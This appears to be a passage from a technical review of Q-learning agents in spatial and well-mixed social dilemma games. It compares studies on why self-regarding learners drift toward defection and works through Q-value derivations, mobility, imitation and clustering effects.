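Broader statements about the literature are also imprecise. Fan, Song and colleagues write in *Incorporating social payoff into reinforcement learning promotes cooperation* (2022) that most studies have found that Q-learning fails to solve the problem of cooperation in well-mixed populations and homogeneous networks (those in which every player has the same number of neighbours, such as a full lattice). They also report that self-regarding Q-learning allows cooperators to coexist with defectors at high temptations. However, players' rewards in their model include the neighbours' payoffs, which may partly explain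 the coexistence.

Mangold and colleagues say that the levels on their full lattice agree with earlier results from the same learning framework. But one study they cite, *Interaction state Q-learning promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), defines a player's state by its neighbours' strategies and also gives players information about their neighbours' payoffs. The agreement would confirm the self-regarding result only if the comparison involved players without this information. If players who see only the strategies really do cooperate as rarely as self-regarding ones, then seeing what the neighbours did makes little difference by itself.

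### Self-regarding learners without a lattice

The lattice studies do not show how much of the outcome depends on having fixed neighbours. Zhang and colleagues simulated 10,000 self-regarding learners in a well-mixed population, where everyone plays everyone else. In each round, the program draws one player, who plays all the others and receives the average payoff. Only this player can explore, update its Q-table and change its state. The others take the action that their Q-tables favour.

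In their game, each player receives 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A cooperator facing a defector receives an adjustable payoff S, and the defector receives 6 + S. The game is a strict prisoner's dilemma when S is between 0 and 2. When S is between 2 and 6, it is a snowdrift game, in which a player does better by choosing the opposite of the other player's move.

In the prisoner's dilemma with S = 1.5, cooperation declined steadily to ε/2, which was 0.01. This is a full collapse. If a share p of the other players cooperate, the average payoffs are

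cooperator: 6p + 1.5(1 − p)

defector: 7.5p + 2(1 − p)

The defector's advantage is 0.5 + p, which is largest when everyone else cooperates but remains positive even when everyone else defects. Players therefore never have a reason to settle on a mixture of cooperation and defection.

The update rule determines the Q-tables at the end of the decline. With γ = 0.9 and everyone else defecting, permanent defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while cooperating once and then returning to defection is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.5. In both rows, the Q-value of cooperation is therefore 0.5 lower than that of defection, which is the payoff lost by cooperating once. Zhang and colleagues derive a final table in this way and report that the population's average table approaches it.

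The value of defecting after defection settles first, and the value of cooperating after cooperation takes much longer and settles last. A player at the floor cooperates in about one turn in 100, so it cooperates twice in a row only about once in 10,000 turns.

Zhang and colleagues also analysed how a single learner reaches defection when each action earns a fixed payoff and defection earns more. Without exploration, the learner ends up always cooperating, always defecting, or alternating between the two. Exploration can dislodge it from cooperation or alternation, but once it has settled into defection, it always returns there. When exploration is rare, a cooperating learner tends to move to alternation before it reaches defection.

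The Q-table has one row for having just cooperated and one for having just defected, so a cooperator can learn to defect in two steps. When it tries defection, it may learn that defecting after cooperation is worthwhile, while the other row still favours cooperating after defection. It then alternates between the two actions until it learns from further trials that defecting twice in a row is better still. More exploration and a larger difference between the payoffs both speed up the shift to defection.

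The snowdrift results show that these learners do not abandon cooperation in every game. Cooperators and defectors earn the same when the share of cooperators is

p* = (S − 2)/(2S − 2)

When S = 3, for example, p* is one quarter. This is also the stable level predicted by the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution in which strategies spread if they earn more than average. The learners' cooperation level stayed close to this prediction much of the time, but occasionally it rose sharply and then fell back, so its average was somewhat higher than predicted.

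These bursts happen because the values in each row of a player's Q-table converge when both actions have the same payoff, which leaves the player with no preference. If cooperation then rises by chance, both actions earn more than before, and a player who explores may find that the other action earns more than its Q-value. Most players are defectors at this point, so more switch to cooperation than away from it, which raises payoffs again and makes the burst grow. The burst ends because defectors earn more than cooperators whenever the share of cooperators is above p*.

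A higher discount factor makes the bursts larger and less frequent, while a higher learning rate makes them smaller and more frequent. More exploration makes them larger and more frequent. When Zhang and colleagues used payoffs for which p* was one half, the bursts faded. The bursts did not occur in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection always gives a higher payoff and players' preference for it does not weaken.

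A single snapshot would overstate the usual amount of cooperation if taken during a burst and understate the average if taken between bursts. This is a good reason to average f_C over a long final period, as the lattice studies do.

### Comparing the results

The next table lists these results alongside two from Ku and colleagues, whose players observe their neighbours. Where researchers plot the cooperation level without giving a number, the last column has a description marked as plotted.

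| Study | Game | State | Population | α, γ, ε | ε/2 | Cooperation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mangold and colleagues | Weak dilemma, b between 1 and 2 | Own last action | 100 × 100 lattice | 0.75, 0.8, 0.02 | 0.01 | Low, but never zero (plotted) |
| Li and colleagues, without reputation | Weak dilemma, b = 1.6 | Own last action | 200 × 200 lattice | 0.8, 0.8, 0.02 | 0.01 | Low, probably above ε/2 (plotted) |
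| Du and colleagues, without reputation | Weak dilemma, several values of b | Own last action | Square lattice, size not stated | 0.1, 0.95, 0.01 | 0.005 | Low (plotted) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Strict dilemma, S = 1.5 | Own last action | 10,000 players, well mixed | 0.9, 0.9, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Snowdrift game, S between 2 and 6 | Own last action | 10,000 players, well mixed | 0.9, 0.9, 0.02 | 0.01 | Somewhat above (S − 2)/(2S − 2) |
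| Ku and colleagues, one neighbour | Donation game, c = 0.1 | Cooperating neighbours | 50 × 50 lattice | 0.1, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.005 | Close to ε/2 |
| Ku and colleagues, three neighbours | Donation game, c = 0.1 | Cooperating neighbours | 50 × 50 lattice | 0.1, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.005 | About 0.29 (calculated) |

The calculated figure comes from how long players keep to one action. With three neighbours, players cooperate for about 6 rounds at a time on average and defect for about 15, so they cooperate in roughly 6 of every 21 rounds. The estimate is rough, because Ku and colleagues find the most cooperation at three neighbours, but the spells they report for two neighbours, about 8 rounds of cooperation and 20 of defection, give the same proportion.

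Ku and colleagues conclude that when each player has one neighbour, cooperation comes solely from exploration. But players change their action in about 2 per cent of rounds, whereas a permanent defector with an exploration rate of 0.01 would cooperate in 0.5 per cent of rounds and change its action in about 1 per cent. Cooperation may therefore be slightly more common than exploration alone would produce.

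Among the self-regarding learners, the full collapse occurred in a well-mixed population, while the evidence for a partial collapse comes from lattices. The games also differ, most of all when almost everyone defects, so this contrast does not by itself show that fixed neighbours protect some cooperation.

When 1 per cent of players cooperate, switching from cooperation to defection gains a player an average of 0.004 per neighbour in the weak dilemma with b = 1.4 (0.4 from each cooperator and nothing from each defector), and about 0.5 per partner in the strict dilemma of Zhang and colleagues. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 more than mutual defection in the weak game and 4 more in the strict one. Relative to that difference, the incentive to defect is about 30 times as large in the strict game. Self-regarding learners might therefore collapse fully on a lattice too if they played a strict dilemma.

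The letter b means different things in different papers. It stands for the temptation in the weak dilemma, but Zhang and colleagues use it for the payoff S, while Ku and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use it for the cost of cooperating. A high b can therefore mean a severe dilemma in one paper and a mild one in another. At the upper end of the range Zhang and colleagues studied, b is high enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game.

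The learning parameters may also explain some of the differences. When Ku and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.7 or below, cooperation became negligible for every number of neighbours they tried. Their players observe their neighbours, so the same limit may not apply to self-regarding learners. But simulations of self-regarding learners use discount factors from 0.6 to 0.95, so results from the two ends of that range may not be comparable.

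Run length matters because some experiences are rare. At the floor, with ε = 0.02, a player would cooperate on two consecutive steps about twice in a run of 20,000 steps and about ten times in a run of 100,000. Its estimate of the value of continued cooperation could still be out of date when the shorter run ended. Starting values can last even longer in larger tables. In Zhao and colleagues' runs that ended in full defection, players rarely met groups with three or more cooperators, and their values for those states remained largely random, as at the start.

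The simulations by Mangold and colleagues and Li and colleagues are similar enough to compare directly, and cooperation appears to collapse only partially in both. The simulations by Zhang and colleagues differ from these in both the game and the population structure, so a comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. One could separate these effects by keeping the lattice and learning parameters of Mangold and colleagues and lowering S slightly below zero, so that a player facing a defector scores less by cooperating than by defecting. If cooperation then fell to ε/2, that would indicate that some players keep cooperating in the weak dilemma because S equals P, not because of the lattice alone.

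## The view that cooperators fail because they cannot see their surroundings

Mangold and colleagues find it unsurprising that defectors dominate on a lattice of self-regarding learners. Players have little or no information about their surroundings, so cooperators lack what the researchers call topological awareness, which roughly means knowing where the other cooperators are. Without it, the researchers argue, cooperators cannot form clusters, which leaves them open to invasion by defectors. They give this explanation in a single sentence of their introduction, but we can work out the steps from the rules of the model.

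### From missing information to missing clusters

A self-regarding learner observes only its own last action, so it can learn about its neighbours only from its payoff, which is a single sum. From that sum and its own action, a player could work out how many neighbours cooperated but not which ones. For example, a cooperator that earns 2 in the weak dilemma has two cooperating neighbours, which could be any of six pairs among its four neighbours. A self-regarding learner doesn't keep even this count, because its update rule blends each payoff with earlier ones.

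Knowing which neighbours cooperated would help a player only if it could act on that knowledge. It has to take the same action against all four neighbours, and on a full lattice it cannot move away from defectors.

If cooperators end up scattered at random as a result and make up 30 per cent of players, cooperators and defectors both have 1.2 cooperating neighbours on average. At b = 1.4, cooperators then earn 1.2 per round and defectors earn 1.68. To earn as much as defectors, cooperators would need 1.4 times as many cooperating neighbours. Copying tends to create this difference, but a self-regarding learner can start cooperating anywhere, even among four defectors.

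These steps explain why network reciprocity cannot work in its usual form, but clusters may not protect cooperators who learn from their own payoffs. At b = 1.4, a player inside a solid cluster earns 4 by cooperating and would earn 5.6 by defecting. An imitator there never discovers this because it has only cooperators to copy, but a learner discovers it by exploring. Cooperation remains the better choice for the learner only if its defection leads neighbours to defect too, and it eventually loses more from their defection than it gained from its own. The argument about awareness does not imply that neighbours will respond this way.

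"Invasion" also means something different among learners. In an imitation model, defectors spread because their neighbours copy them. Self-regarding learners copy nobody, so a defector can influence a neighbouring cooperator only by lowering its payoff.

### Moving without looking

Mangold and colleagues first let players change their surroundings without giving them any information. They emptied some sites and added a third action besides cooperating and defecting, which moves the player to a random vacant site next to it. They set b to 1.4 and used the same learning parameters as for players who could not move.

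An attempt to move succeeds with a fixed probability, the mobility rate. If it succeeds, the player plays a game at its new site. If it fails, or if there is no vacant site nearby, the player skips its game and keeps its current strategy. At a mobility rate of 0.01, a player that keeps trying needs about 100 attempts on average to move once, even with a vacant site beside it.

Cooperation was lowest on nearly full lattices and rose as they became emptier, as it does when agents cannot move. Mobility made little difference, and cooperation stayed within a narrow range. At the lower densities shown, cooperation was lowest when the mobility rate was close to zero.

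The researchers also write that cooperation decreases when players are mobile, which seems to contradict this last result. Both statements can be true if the option to move lowers cooperation in general and lowers it most when moves usually fail. Mangold and colleagues treat a mobility rate of zero as equivalent to the model without movement, but the two are not quite the same, because players at a rate of zero still have a third action, which in practice lets them sit out a game.

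Mangold and colleagues explain the low levels of cooperation by noting that players who try to move and fail stay where they are. Nearby defectors can then keep exploiting any cooperators among them, and the high payoffs reinforce defection. This explanation depends partly on missing information, since the players cannot find other cooperators to join, but also on the rewards for defecting, which would exist even if everyone could see the whole lattice.

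The experiment is a weak test of the awareness argument. The argument implies that blind movement should do little to bring cooperators together, and the results fit. But an explanation based only on rewards makes a similar prediction, because a defector earns b times as much as a cooperator would at the same site, wherever the player moves.

Players also may not need to see their surroundings to leave bad ones. *Does mobility decrease cooperation?* (Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon, 2007) describes an earlier model by Aktipis in which cooperators walk away after a defection, so they need to know only how their last encounter went. Cooperators who follow this rule can invade a population of defectors and then resist invasion.

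A Q-learner's own payoffs can prompt a similar response. If a cooperator has had three cooperating neighbours for a long time, its value for continued cooperation is close to 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. If all three neighbours then switch to defection, each further round of cooperation earns nothing and lowers this value by 15 per cent, so that it would be about 3 after ten rounds. The player would change its behaviour once the value of another action exceeded that of cooperation, which could happen before the tenth round.

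The new behaviour could be moving or defecting. Under Aktipis's rule, cooperators respond to defection only by leaving. Mangold and colleagues' players can also stay and defect, which earns a higher payoff than cooperating whenever at least one neighbour cooperates. This option may explain their failure to form clusters as much as their lack of information does.

### Copying the best neighbour

In the next experiment, Mangold and colleagues replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with a single action, "copy the best neighbour", in which a player adopts the strategy of the neighbour with the highest payoff. The only other action is to move at random. They kept b, the learning rate and the discount factor unchanged but raised the exploration rate from 0.02 to 0.15, and averaged the results over 20 runs of 100,000 steps each.

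The players' Q-tables still contain no information about their neighbours. A player's state is its current strategy, so it learns only whether copying or moving has brought higher payoffs when it is a cooperator and when it is a defector. It cannot learn to copy in some neighbourhoods and move in others. The program looks up the best neighbour only after the player has decided to copy.

Players also can no longer start cooperating on their own, because exploration now makes them copy or move at random. The cooperation level can therefore fall to exactly zero, whereas it would stay at 0.075 or above if the two actions were "cooperate" and "defect".

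Cooperation fell to zero at almost all combinations of density and mobility when players had access to the best neighbour's strategy. These players cooperated less than the uninformed ones. If copying the best neighbour counts as awareness, then awareness is not enough to sustain cooperation.

Cooperation survived mainly among slow-moving players near a density of 0.593. This is the percolation threshold of the square lattice, the density at which randomly occupied sites first form a connected group that spans a very large lattice. Players are split into separate groups well below the threshold, but well above it nearly all of them belong to one connected group, through which defection can spread. As the players became slower, the peak in cooperation moved towards the threshold.

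Going from no movement to slight movement abruptly raised cooperation at densities around the threshold and lowered it at smaller ones. Mangold and colleagues also followed populations that started in a striped pattern at the threshold density. When every attempted move to a vacant site succeeded, defection took over within about 110 steps. At a mobility rate of 0.01, clusters of cooperators remained after 100,000 steps.

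In another set of snapshots, at a density of 0.6 and a mobility rate of 0.1, players who copied tended to be cooperators in clusters, while those who moved were mostly defectors. The payoffs may explain this difference. A defector whose neighbours have all copied it earns nothing, and copying another defector would not help, but moving may bring it next to new cooperators. A cooperator in a cluster already gets a steady payoff and loses it by leaving. Both can learn whether to move or stay without seeing any other player.

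Mobile defectors are dangerous to clusters of copiers. A defector that moves into a gap beside three cooperators earns 4.2 at b = 1.4, and no cooperator can earn more than 4, so each of the three becomes a defector if it copies before the payoffs change. On a sparse lattice, two cooperating neighbours may be enough for a defector to spread. Players average only about 2.4 neighbours at the threshold density, and a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2.8, compared with 2 for a cooperator in the same position.

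A similar pattern appears without any learning. In the model of Vainstein and colleagues, all players copy their best neighbour in every round and then try to move at random, also with b = 1.4 on a 100 by 100 lattice. At a density of 0.7, about 20 per cent of players cooperate when nobody moves, and cooperators die out when the mobility rate exceeds about 0.33. At a density of 0.9, about 52 per cent cooperate when nobody moves, and some cooperation survives at every mobility rate. At low densities, any movement eliminates cooperation.

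In this model too, a little movement raises cooperation at intermediate densities. With a mobility rate of 0.1, the share of cooperators peaks at a density of about 0.75. Vainstein and colleagues compare empty sites to pins because they slow or stop waves of strategy changes. If players move before they copy a strategy rather than after, cooperators can take over the whole population at some densities.

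Mangold and colleagues describe their curve as qualitatively analogous to the earlier one and see the similarity as a useful benchmark for their algorithm. The similarity also means that copying, empty sites and slow movement can produce a peak like theirs without Q-learning. Learning adds a division of roles, since defectors come to prefer moving and cooperators come to prefer copying.

### How persisting players shield the copiers

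Finally, Mangold and colleagues added a third action, "persist", to copying and moving. A player that persists keeps its strategy and its position. With this action available, cooperation peaked higher and appeared where it had been absent, notably among slow-moving players just below the percolation threshold.

Snapshots from this region show clusters of cooperators containing both copiers and persisters, while the defectors are mostly movers. The researchers describe the relationship between copiers and persisters as symbiotic. Persisters form a barrier around copiers, so copiers have fewer defecting neighbours to copy. Persisters, in turn, earn more in the cluster than they would alone or among defectors.

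When a row of cooperators has a high-earning defector at one end, defection spreads if each cooperator copies its best-earning neighbour. The cooperator next to the defector becomes a defector, which exposes the next cooperator in the row. If the first cooperator instead persists in cooperating however much the defector earns, the one behind it still has only cooperators to copy. The defector keeps earning from the first cooperator, but defection does not spread along the row.

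This protection slows an invasion a great deal but cannot rule it out, because persisters explore too. With three actions and an exploration rate of 0.15, a player that prefers to persist will still copy in 5 per cent of its turns and try to move in another 5 per cent. A persister next to a high-earning defector therefore risks conversion in about 5 per cent of its turns, compared with 90 per cent for a player that prefers to copy.

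The barrier could form even if players gained nothing from choosing different roles. Inside a cluster, a player remains a cooperator, stays where it is and earns the same payoff whether it copies or persists, so its learned values for the two actions should become nearly equal. At the edge, copiers turn into defectors more often than persisters do, so the cooperators left there would eventually be mainly persisters.

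In *Spatial social dilemmas*, Vainstein and Arenzon (2015) describe similar protection by empty sites, which can shield groups of cooperators for long periods in imitation models without movement. Defection cannot pass through a persister or an empty site, but a persister also contributes to its neighbours' payoffs.

Adding "persist" made no difference when the mobility rate was zero, possibly because players could already do nearly the same thing by trying to move. At that rate every attempt to move fails, so the player keeps its strategy and its site. The main difference is that a player that persists also plays a game and collects a payoff.

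Persisting matters to the awareness argument because it requires no information. The players at the edge of a cluster protect it by ignoring how much their neighbours earn. Copiers use this information, which makes them vulnerable to a successful defector. Cooperation increased when players gained an action that let them ignore their neighbours' earnings.

### Separating information from imitation

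The next table compares the four sets of actions that Mangold and colleagues studied.

| Actions | What players use about their neighbours | Can players start cooperating by themselves? | Exploration rate | Cooperation at b = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, defect | Nothing beyond their own payoff | Yes | 0.02 | Low on a full lattice, higher on emptier ones |
| Cooperate, defect, move | Nothing beyond their own payoff | Yes | 0.02 | Within a narrow range, lowest when moves rarely succeed |
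| Copy the best, move | Payoffs and strategies, when copying | No | 0.15 | Zero at most settings, with a peak near density 0.593 |
| Copy the best, persist, move | Payoffs and strategies, when copying | No | 0.15 | Higher peaks, and cooperation at some settings where it was absent |

Players in the third row have information about their neighbours that players in the second row lack, but they also imitate, cannot choose cooperation directly and explore far more often. Any of these differences could affect the outcome. Ordinary network reciprocity among imitators is enough to explain why cooperation survives near the percolation threshold. Imitation or exploration could be the cause of its disappearance elsewhere, so that disappearance does not prove that information about neighbours is useless.

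A cleaner experiment would keep "cooperate" and "defect" as the only actions and vary only the state. One group of players would observe their own last action, and another would observe which of their four neighbours had just cooperated. The second group would need Q-tables with 32 entries, one for each of the two actions in each of the 16 possible patterns. If missing information causes the collapse, the second group should cooperate more, and its cooperators should cluster more than expected by chance.

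Research on movement has come closer to separating the two factors. *Game Theoretical Interactions of Moving Agents* (Yu and Helbing, 2009) models players who work out what they would earn at vacant sites within range and move to the best one. Imitation is a separate, optional step. Without it, the number of cooperators stays constant, so any clusters must come from informed movement. Yu and Helbing report that such movement can promote cooperation when players also imitate.

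Clusters can also form when the players learn how to move. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, placed 448 permanent cooperators and 192 permanent defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators produce a resource that everyone consumes. Each player uses Q-learning to decide whether to stay or step left or right. It observes the resource and the crowding on its own patch and the two next to it, but not whether the other players cooperate.

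Zhang and Zhao measured how unevenly the cooperators were spread, on a scale where random placement gives about 1. The result was 0.94 when everyone moved at random, 24.7 when only the cooperators learned, and 7.9 when the defectors learned at the same rate as the cooperators. They then replaced the cooperators' Q-tables with a simplified version of the learned behaviour, and strong clustering remained. When they removed the preference for richer neighbouring patches from this version, the figure fell to between 0.8 and 1.2.

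This is good evidence for one step of the awareness argument. Local information and the ability to move can bring cooperators together without imitation, and the clusters disappear when players stop responding to that information. But no player in the model can switch between cooperation and defection, so we cannot tell from it whether clusters would keep learners cooperating.

*Q-learning-based migration leading to spontaneous emergence of segregation* (He, Geng and colleagues, 2022) reports that adaptive migration can let cooperation dominate a dense population, and attributes this to stronger network reciprocity.

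In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) tested whether cooperators need to be selective. They simulated 900 players on a square lattice in the weak dilemma. The players use neural networks instead of Q-tables and observe what their four neighbours did in the last four rounds. Each round, a player chooses which neighbours it is willing to play, and two neighbours play only if both agree.

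When players could refuse to play with some of their neighbours, 98 per cent cooperated at b = 1.2, and cooperators formed growing clusters. When players learned only whether to cooperate or defect, 18 per cent cooperated, although they could still observe their neighbours' actions. At b = 1.2, observing neighbours was therefore far less effective than being able to refuse some of them. At b = 1.1, however, 99 per cent cooperated even without the option to refuse.

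In this study, each player's reward includes, besides their own payoff, a comparison with the average payoff that players across the population earn from the opposite action. The weight of this comparison depends on how many neighbours took that opposite action. Ren and Zeng designed the comparison to bring some of the social learning of imitation models into reinforcement learning. The high cooperation at b = 1.1 may come partly from this comparison, so it isn't evidence that observation alone is enough.

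There is also evidence that learners can cooperate without observing others. Zheng and colleagues studied two Q-learners who each saw only their own last action in a donation game with cost c and benefit 1 + c. Mutual cooperation was stable for c up to about 0.22. Between 0.22 and 0.32, a pair could settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on how it started. When each player saw the other's last action instead, cooperation was unstable even at low costs.

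A pair is much simpler than a lattice. A player with only one partner can infer from its own action and payoff exactly what the partner did, and it has nobody else to form a cluster with. The result therefore shows only that self-regarding learning does not always lead to defection. On the lattice, Ku and colleagues found moderate cooperation, with no obvious spatial patterns, among players who count their cooperating neighbours. This suggests that learners can sustain some cooperation without clusters.

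On the evidence so far, awareness is therefore not sufficient for cooperation. Players who could copy their best neighbour mostly ended up defecting, and at b = 1.2 so did most of Ren and Zeng's players when they could observe their neighbours but not refuse to play with them. Nobody has shown that awareness is necessary either, and there was cooperation between pairs who saw only their own actions. Cooperators probably do need to respond to local conditions in some way to find one another by moving. But that concerns how clusters form, and Mangold and colleagues' explanation also depends on clusters making cooperation worthwhile for a player who could earn more by defecting.

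## The view that learning from one's own reward leads to defection on any network

Another explanation of the collapse is based on rewards rather than information. A player that learns only from its own rewards can discover that defecting yields a higher payoff than cooperating, as easily inside a cluster of cooperators as anywhere else. On this view, cooperators that found one another would soon stop cooperating, whatever the shape of the network. Mangold and colleagues appeal to the same incentive when they write that higher individual rewards reinforce defection, although in their introduction they attribute the collapse to missing information.

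### What a player compares its payoff with

At the straight boundary in the weak dilemma with b = 1.4, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3, while the defector opposite, with one cooperating neighbour, earns 1.4.

| Player at the boundary | What an imitator compares | What a learner compares |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Its own 3 with the defector's 1.4, so it keeps cooperating | Its own 3 with the 4.2 it would earn by defecting, so it defects |
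| Defector | Its own 1.4 with the cooperator's 3, so it starts cooperating | Its own 1.4 with the 1 it would earn by cooperating, so it keeps defecting |

The imitator's comparison reflects the effects of both strategy and site. The defector earns less because it has fewer cooperating neighbours, even though defecting yields a higher payoff at any given site. A learner tries both actions at the same site, so the site cannot give either one an advantage.

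Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, simulated players on a square lattice who compare the payoffs from their own two actions, with their neighbours' actions held fixed. The probability that a player switches follows the Fermi formula, with the payoff from its other action replacing a neighbour's payoff. At their noise level of 0.25 and b = 1.4, the cooperator at the boundary would switch to defection with 99 per cent probability, whereas a Fermi imitator comparing itself with the defector opposite would copy it with 0.2 per cent probability.

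As the noise approached zero, selfish players in the strict prisoner's dilemma all ended up defecting. Szabó and Szolnoki then let players count their neighbours' payoffs from the shared games as much as their own, and general defection no longer occurred. For the cooperator at the boundary, its own payoff and those it gives its neighbours add up to 7.4 if it cooperates and 4.2 if it defects, so it keeps cooperating. These players had the same lattice and neighbours as the selfish ones, so the difference in outcome came from what they tried to maximize.

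### Why the discount factor drops out

Szabó and Szolnoki's players look only one round ahead. Q-learners also estimate future payoffs, and Zheng and colleagues stress in their review that reinforcement learning aims at long-term payoffs. But for a self-regarding learner with steady neighbours, patience does not change the gap between the Q-values of defection and cooperation, so it does not help the learner resist the temptation to defect. The following derivation is not from the literature and uses only the payoffs and the Q-learning update rule.

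Suppose that n of the player's neighbours cooperate in every round, whatever the player does. Cooperating then pays n and defecting pays nb. When the values in the table have stopped changing, each entry equals the payoff plus the discounted best value in the next row:

Q(C, C) = Q(D, C) = n + γV_C

Q(C, D) = Q(D, D) = nb + γV_D

Here V_C is the larger value in the row for "cooperated last time", and V_D is the larger value in the row for "defected last time". The two entries for cooperating are equal because the payoff and the next state depend only on the action the player takes now. The same is true of the two entries for defecting. Both rows therefore contain the same pair of numbers, so V_C and V_D are equal. If V stands for both,

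Q-value gap = (n + γV) − (nb + γV) = −n(b − 1)

The future terms cancel because the player's present action does not affect its later opportunities. In the next round it will face the same neighbours and can again choose either action.

For example, let b = 1.4, n = 2 and γ = 0.8. Defecting forever is worth 2.8/(1 − 0.8) = 14. Cooperating once and defecting from then on is worth 2 + 0.8 × 14 = 13.2. The gap is −0.8, or −2 × 0.4. If γ rises to 0.9, the values become 28 and 27.2, and the gap is still −0.8.

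A higher discount factor does make the gap smaller relative to the values, in the example from about 6 per cent of the value of defecting to about 3 per cent. This can matter to a fast learner in a changing neighbourhood. If one more neighbour cooperates than usual, a single update with α = 0.75 raises the entry for cooperating by 0.75, nearly as much as the gap. The learner may then prefer cooperation for a while, although defection gives a higher payoff on average.

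In the donation game, a cooperator with four neighbours earns nB − 4c and a defector earns nB, so the gap is −4c. It depends neither on γ nor on how many neighbours cooperate. For any payoffs and any number of neighbours k, the same steps give

Q-value gap = n(R − T) + (k − n)(S − P)

In a prisoner's dilemma, R is less than T and S is at most P, so the gap is never positive. The shape of the network can change n and k but cannot make cooperation the better choice. The gap is zero only if a player has no neighbours, or if it plays the weak dilemma, where S equals P, and all its neighbours defect.

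When the neighbours' behaviour varies from round to round but does not depend on the player's actions, n becomes the average number of cooperating neighbours. This formula covers the final table that Zhang and colleagues derived for their well-mixed population, where nearly all partners defect and the gap is S − P, or −0.5.

A learner that observes its neighbours is in much the same position, provided that they do not react to it. It could learn to recognize rounds in which many neighbours are about to cooperate, but in the weak dilemma it gains the most from defecting in those rounds. Observing its neighbours would therefore help it choose when to exploit them.

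### From steady cooperation to defection

The formula describes a table whose values have settled. A learner must reach those values by trial and error, and its table can favour cooperation for some time before then. The player from the first worked example again has four neighbours that always cooperate, with b = 1.4, α = 0.75 and γ = 0.8, but this time it has cooperated long enough for Q(C, C) to settle at 20, while the other three entries are still 0. The figures below come from applying the update rule by hand, not from a simulation.

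Exploration now leads the player to defect for the first time. As before, this raises Q(C, D) only to 4.2, far below the value of cooperating.

In its next turn the player consults the other row, where both entries are 0. Suppose it happens to cooperate. It earns 4 and returns to the state in which cooperating is worth 20, so

Q(D, C) = 0.75 × (4 + 0.8 × 20) = 15

The next exploratory defection leads to a state with a best value of 15 instead of 0, so its own value rises sharply:

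Q(C, D) = 0.25 × 4.2 + 0.75 × (5.6 + 0.8 × 15) = 14.25

Each further trial followed by a return to cooperation corrects both entries a little more.

| Exploratory defection | Q(C, D) afterwards | Q(D, C) after the return to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.2 | 15 |
| Second | 14.25 | 18.75 |
| Third | 19.01 | 19.69 |
| Fourth | 20.77 | 20.38 |

The Q-value of defecting after cooperation rises above 20, the value of continued cooperation, only on the fourth trial, although a single defection followed by steady cooperation is worth 5.6 + 0.8 × 20 = 21.6 all along.

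The player now defects after cooperating but still cooperates after defecting, so it alternates, and the values of these two choices approach about 24.4 and 23.6 respectively. Exploration sometimes makes the player defect twice in a row. The first three times this happens, Q(D, D) rises from 0 to about 18.3, then 22.9, then 24.1. It now exceeds the value of returning to cooperation, so the player settles into defection and Q(D, D) climbs to its long-run value of 28. One round of cooperation is then worth 4 + 0.8 × 28 = 26.4, which is 1.6 less than continued defection, as the formula gives for n = 4.

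With an exploration rate of 0.02, the first four trials would take about 400 turns. The three repeated defections would take about another 600, because an alternating player spends only half its time in the state where they can happen. The whole change would take roughly 1,000 turns, a small part of a 20,000-step run. It follows the sequence that Zhang and colleagues describe for learners with fixed rewards, from cooperation to alternation and then to defection.

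The player may also defect again after its first trial, since Q(D, C) and Q(D, D) are both 0 and the tie can be broken either way. Q(D, D) then rises to 4.2 while Q(D, C) is still 0, so the player keeps defecting. Within eight rounds Q(D, D) is above 20. An exploratory move will eventually take the player back to cooperation, where it stays for a time because Q(C, C) is still 20 and Q(C, D) only 4.2. But the next exploratory defection leads to a state worth nearly 28, which raises Q(C, D) to about 22, so the player then prefers defection in both rows.

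Slower learning delays the change but does not prevent it. On the route through alternation, a player with a learning rate of 0.1 would need at least 25 exploratory defections, instead of four, before it valued defecting after a cooperative move above cooperating again. With an exploration rate of 0.01, that would take at least 5,000 turns. A short simulation of slow learners could therefore end while many of them still cooperated because they had tried defection too few times.

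### What each act of cooperation reinforces

In the weak dilemma, a cooperator adds 1 to the payoff of a cooperating neighbour and b to that of a defecting neighbour. With b = 1.4 and α = 0.75, this raises the Q-table entry the neighbour has just used by 0.75 if it cooperated and by 1.05 if it defected. The cooperator therefore rewards defection 40 per cent more strongly than cooperation, and it cannot withhold the reward from defectors alone.

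In the donation game, a cooperator gives B to each neighbour, whatever that neighbour does. Receiving B therefore favours neither action, and learners turn to defection because cooperating lowers their reward by 4c each round.

In the weak dilemma, unlike in the donation game, the incentive to defect shrinks as cooperators become rarer. At b = 1.4, when 1 per cent of players cooperate, cooperating earns on average only 0.016 less than defecting. One neighbour cooperating by chance can then change a Q-value by far more than this gap, so learners may easily change their preference. The incentive explanation therefore predicts a full collapse in the donation game, at least if learning is slow enough to average out chance events, but allows a partial one in the weak dilemma.

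The fading incentive may also explain part of what Mangold and colleagues found on lattices with empty sites. If players occupy 10 per cent of the sites at random, about 66 per cent of them have no neighbours and in effect flip a coin each round. These isolated players alone bring the cooperation level to about 33 per cent, whatever the temptation. With half the sites occupied, only about 6 per cent of players are isolated, and they contribute about 3 percentage points. Cooperation can therefore be fairly common on a sparse network even if no player has a reason to cooperate.

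### A test for stable behaviour

So far the neighbours have been fixed by assumption. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* gives a test for whole populations in which everyone learns. It begins by assigning each player a preferred action for every state that the player can observe. Everyone follows these preferences except when exploring. The value of taking action a in state o is then

Q(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o, a, o′) Q(o′, g(o′))

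R is the average immediate payoff, T is the probability that the player observes state o′ next, g(o′) is the action assigned to that state, and the sum runs over all possible next states. If the assigned action has the strictly highest value for every player in every state, the pattern is a stable best-response equilibrium, so Q-tables that start close to the equilibrium values return to them. If an assigned action has a lower value than an alternative for any player in any state, no equilibrium with those preferences exists. Exact ties need a separate analysis.

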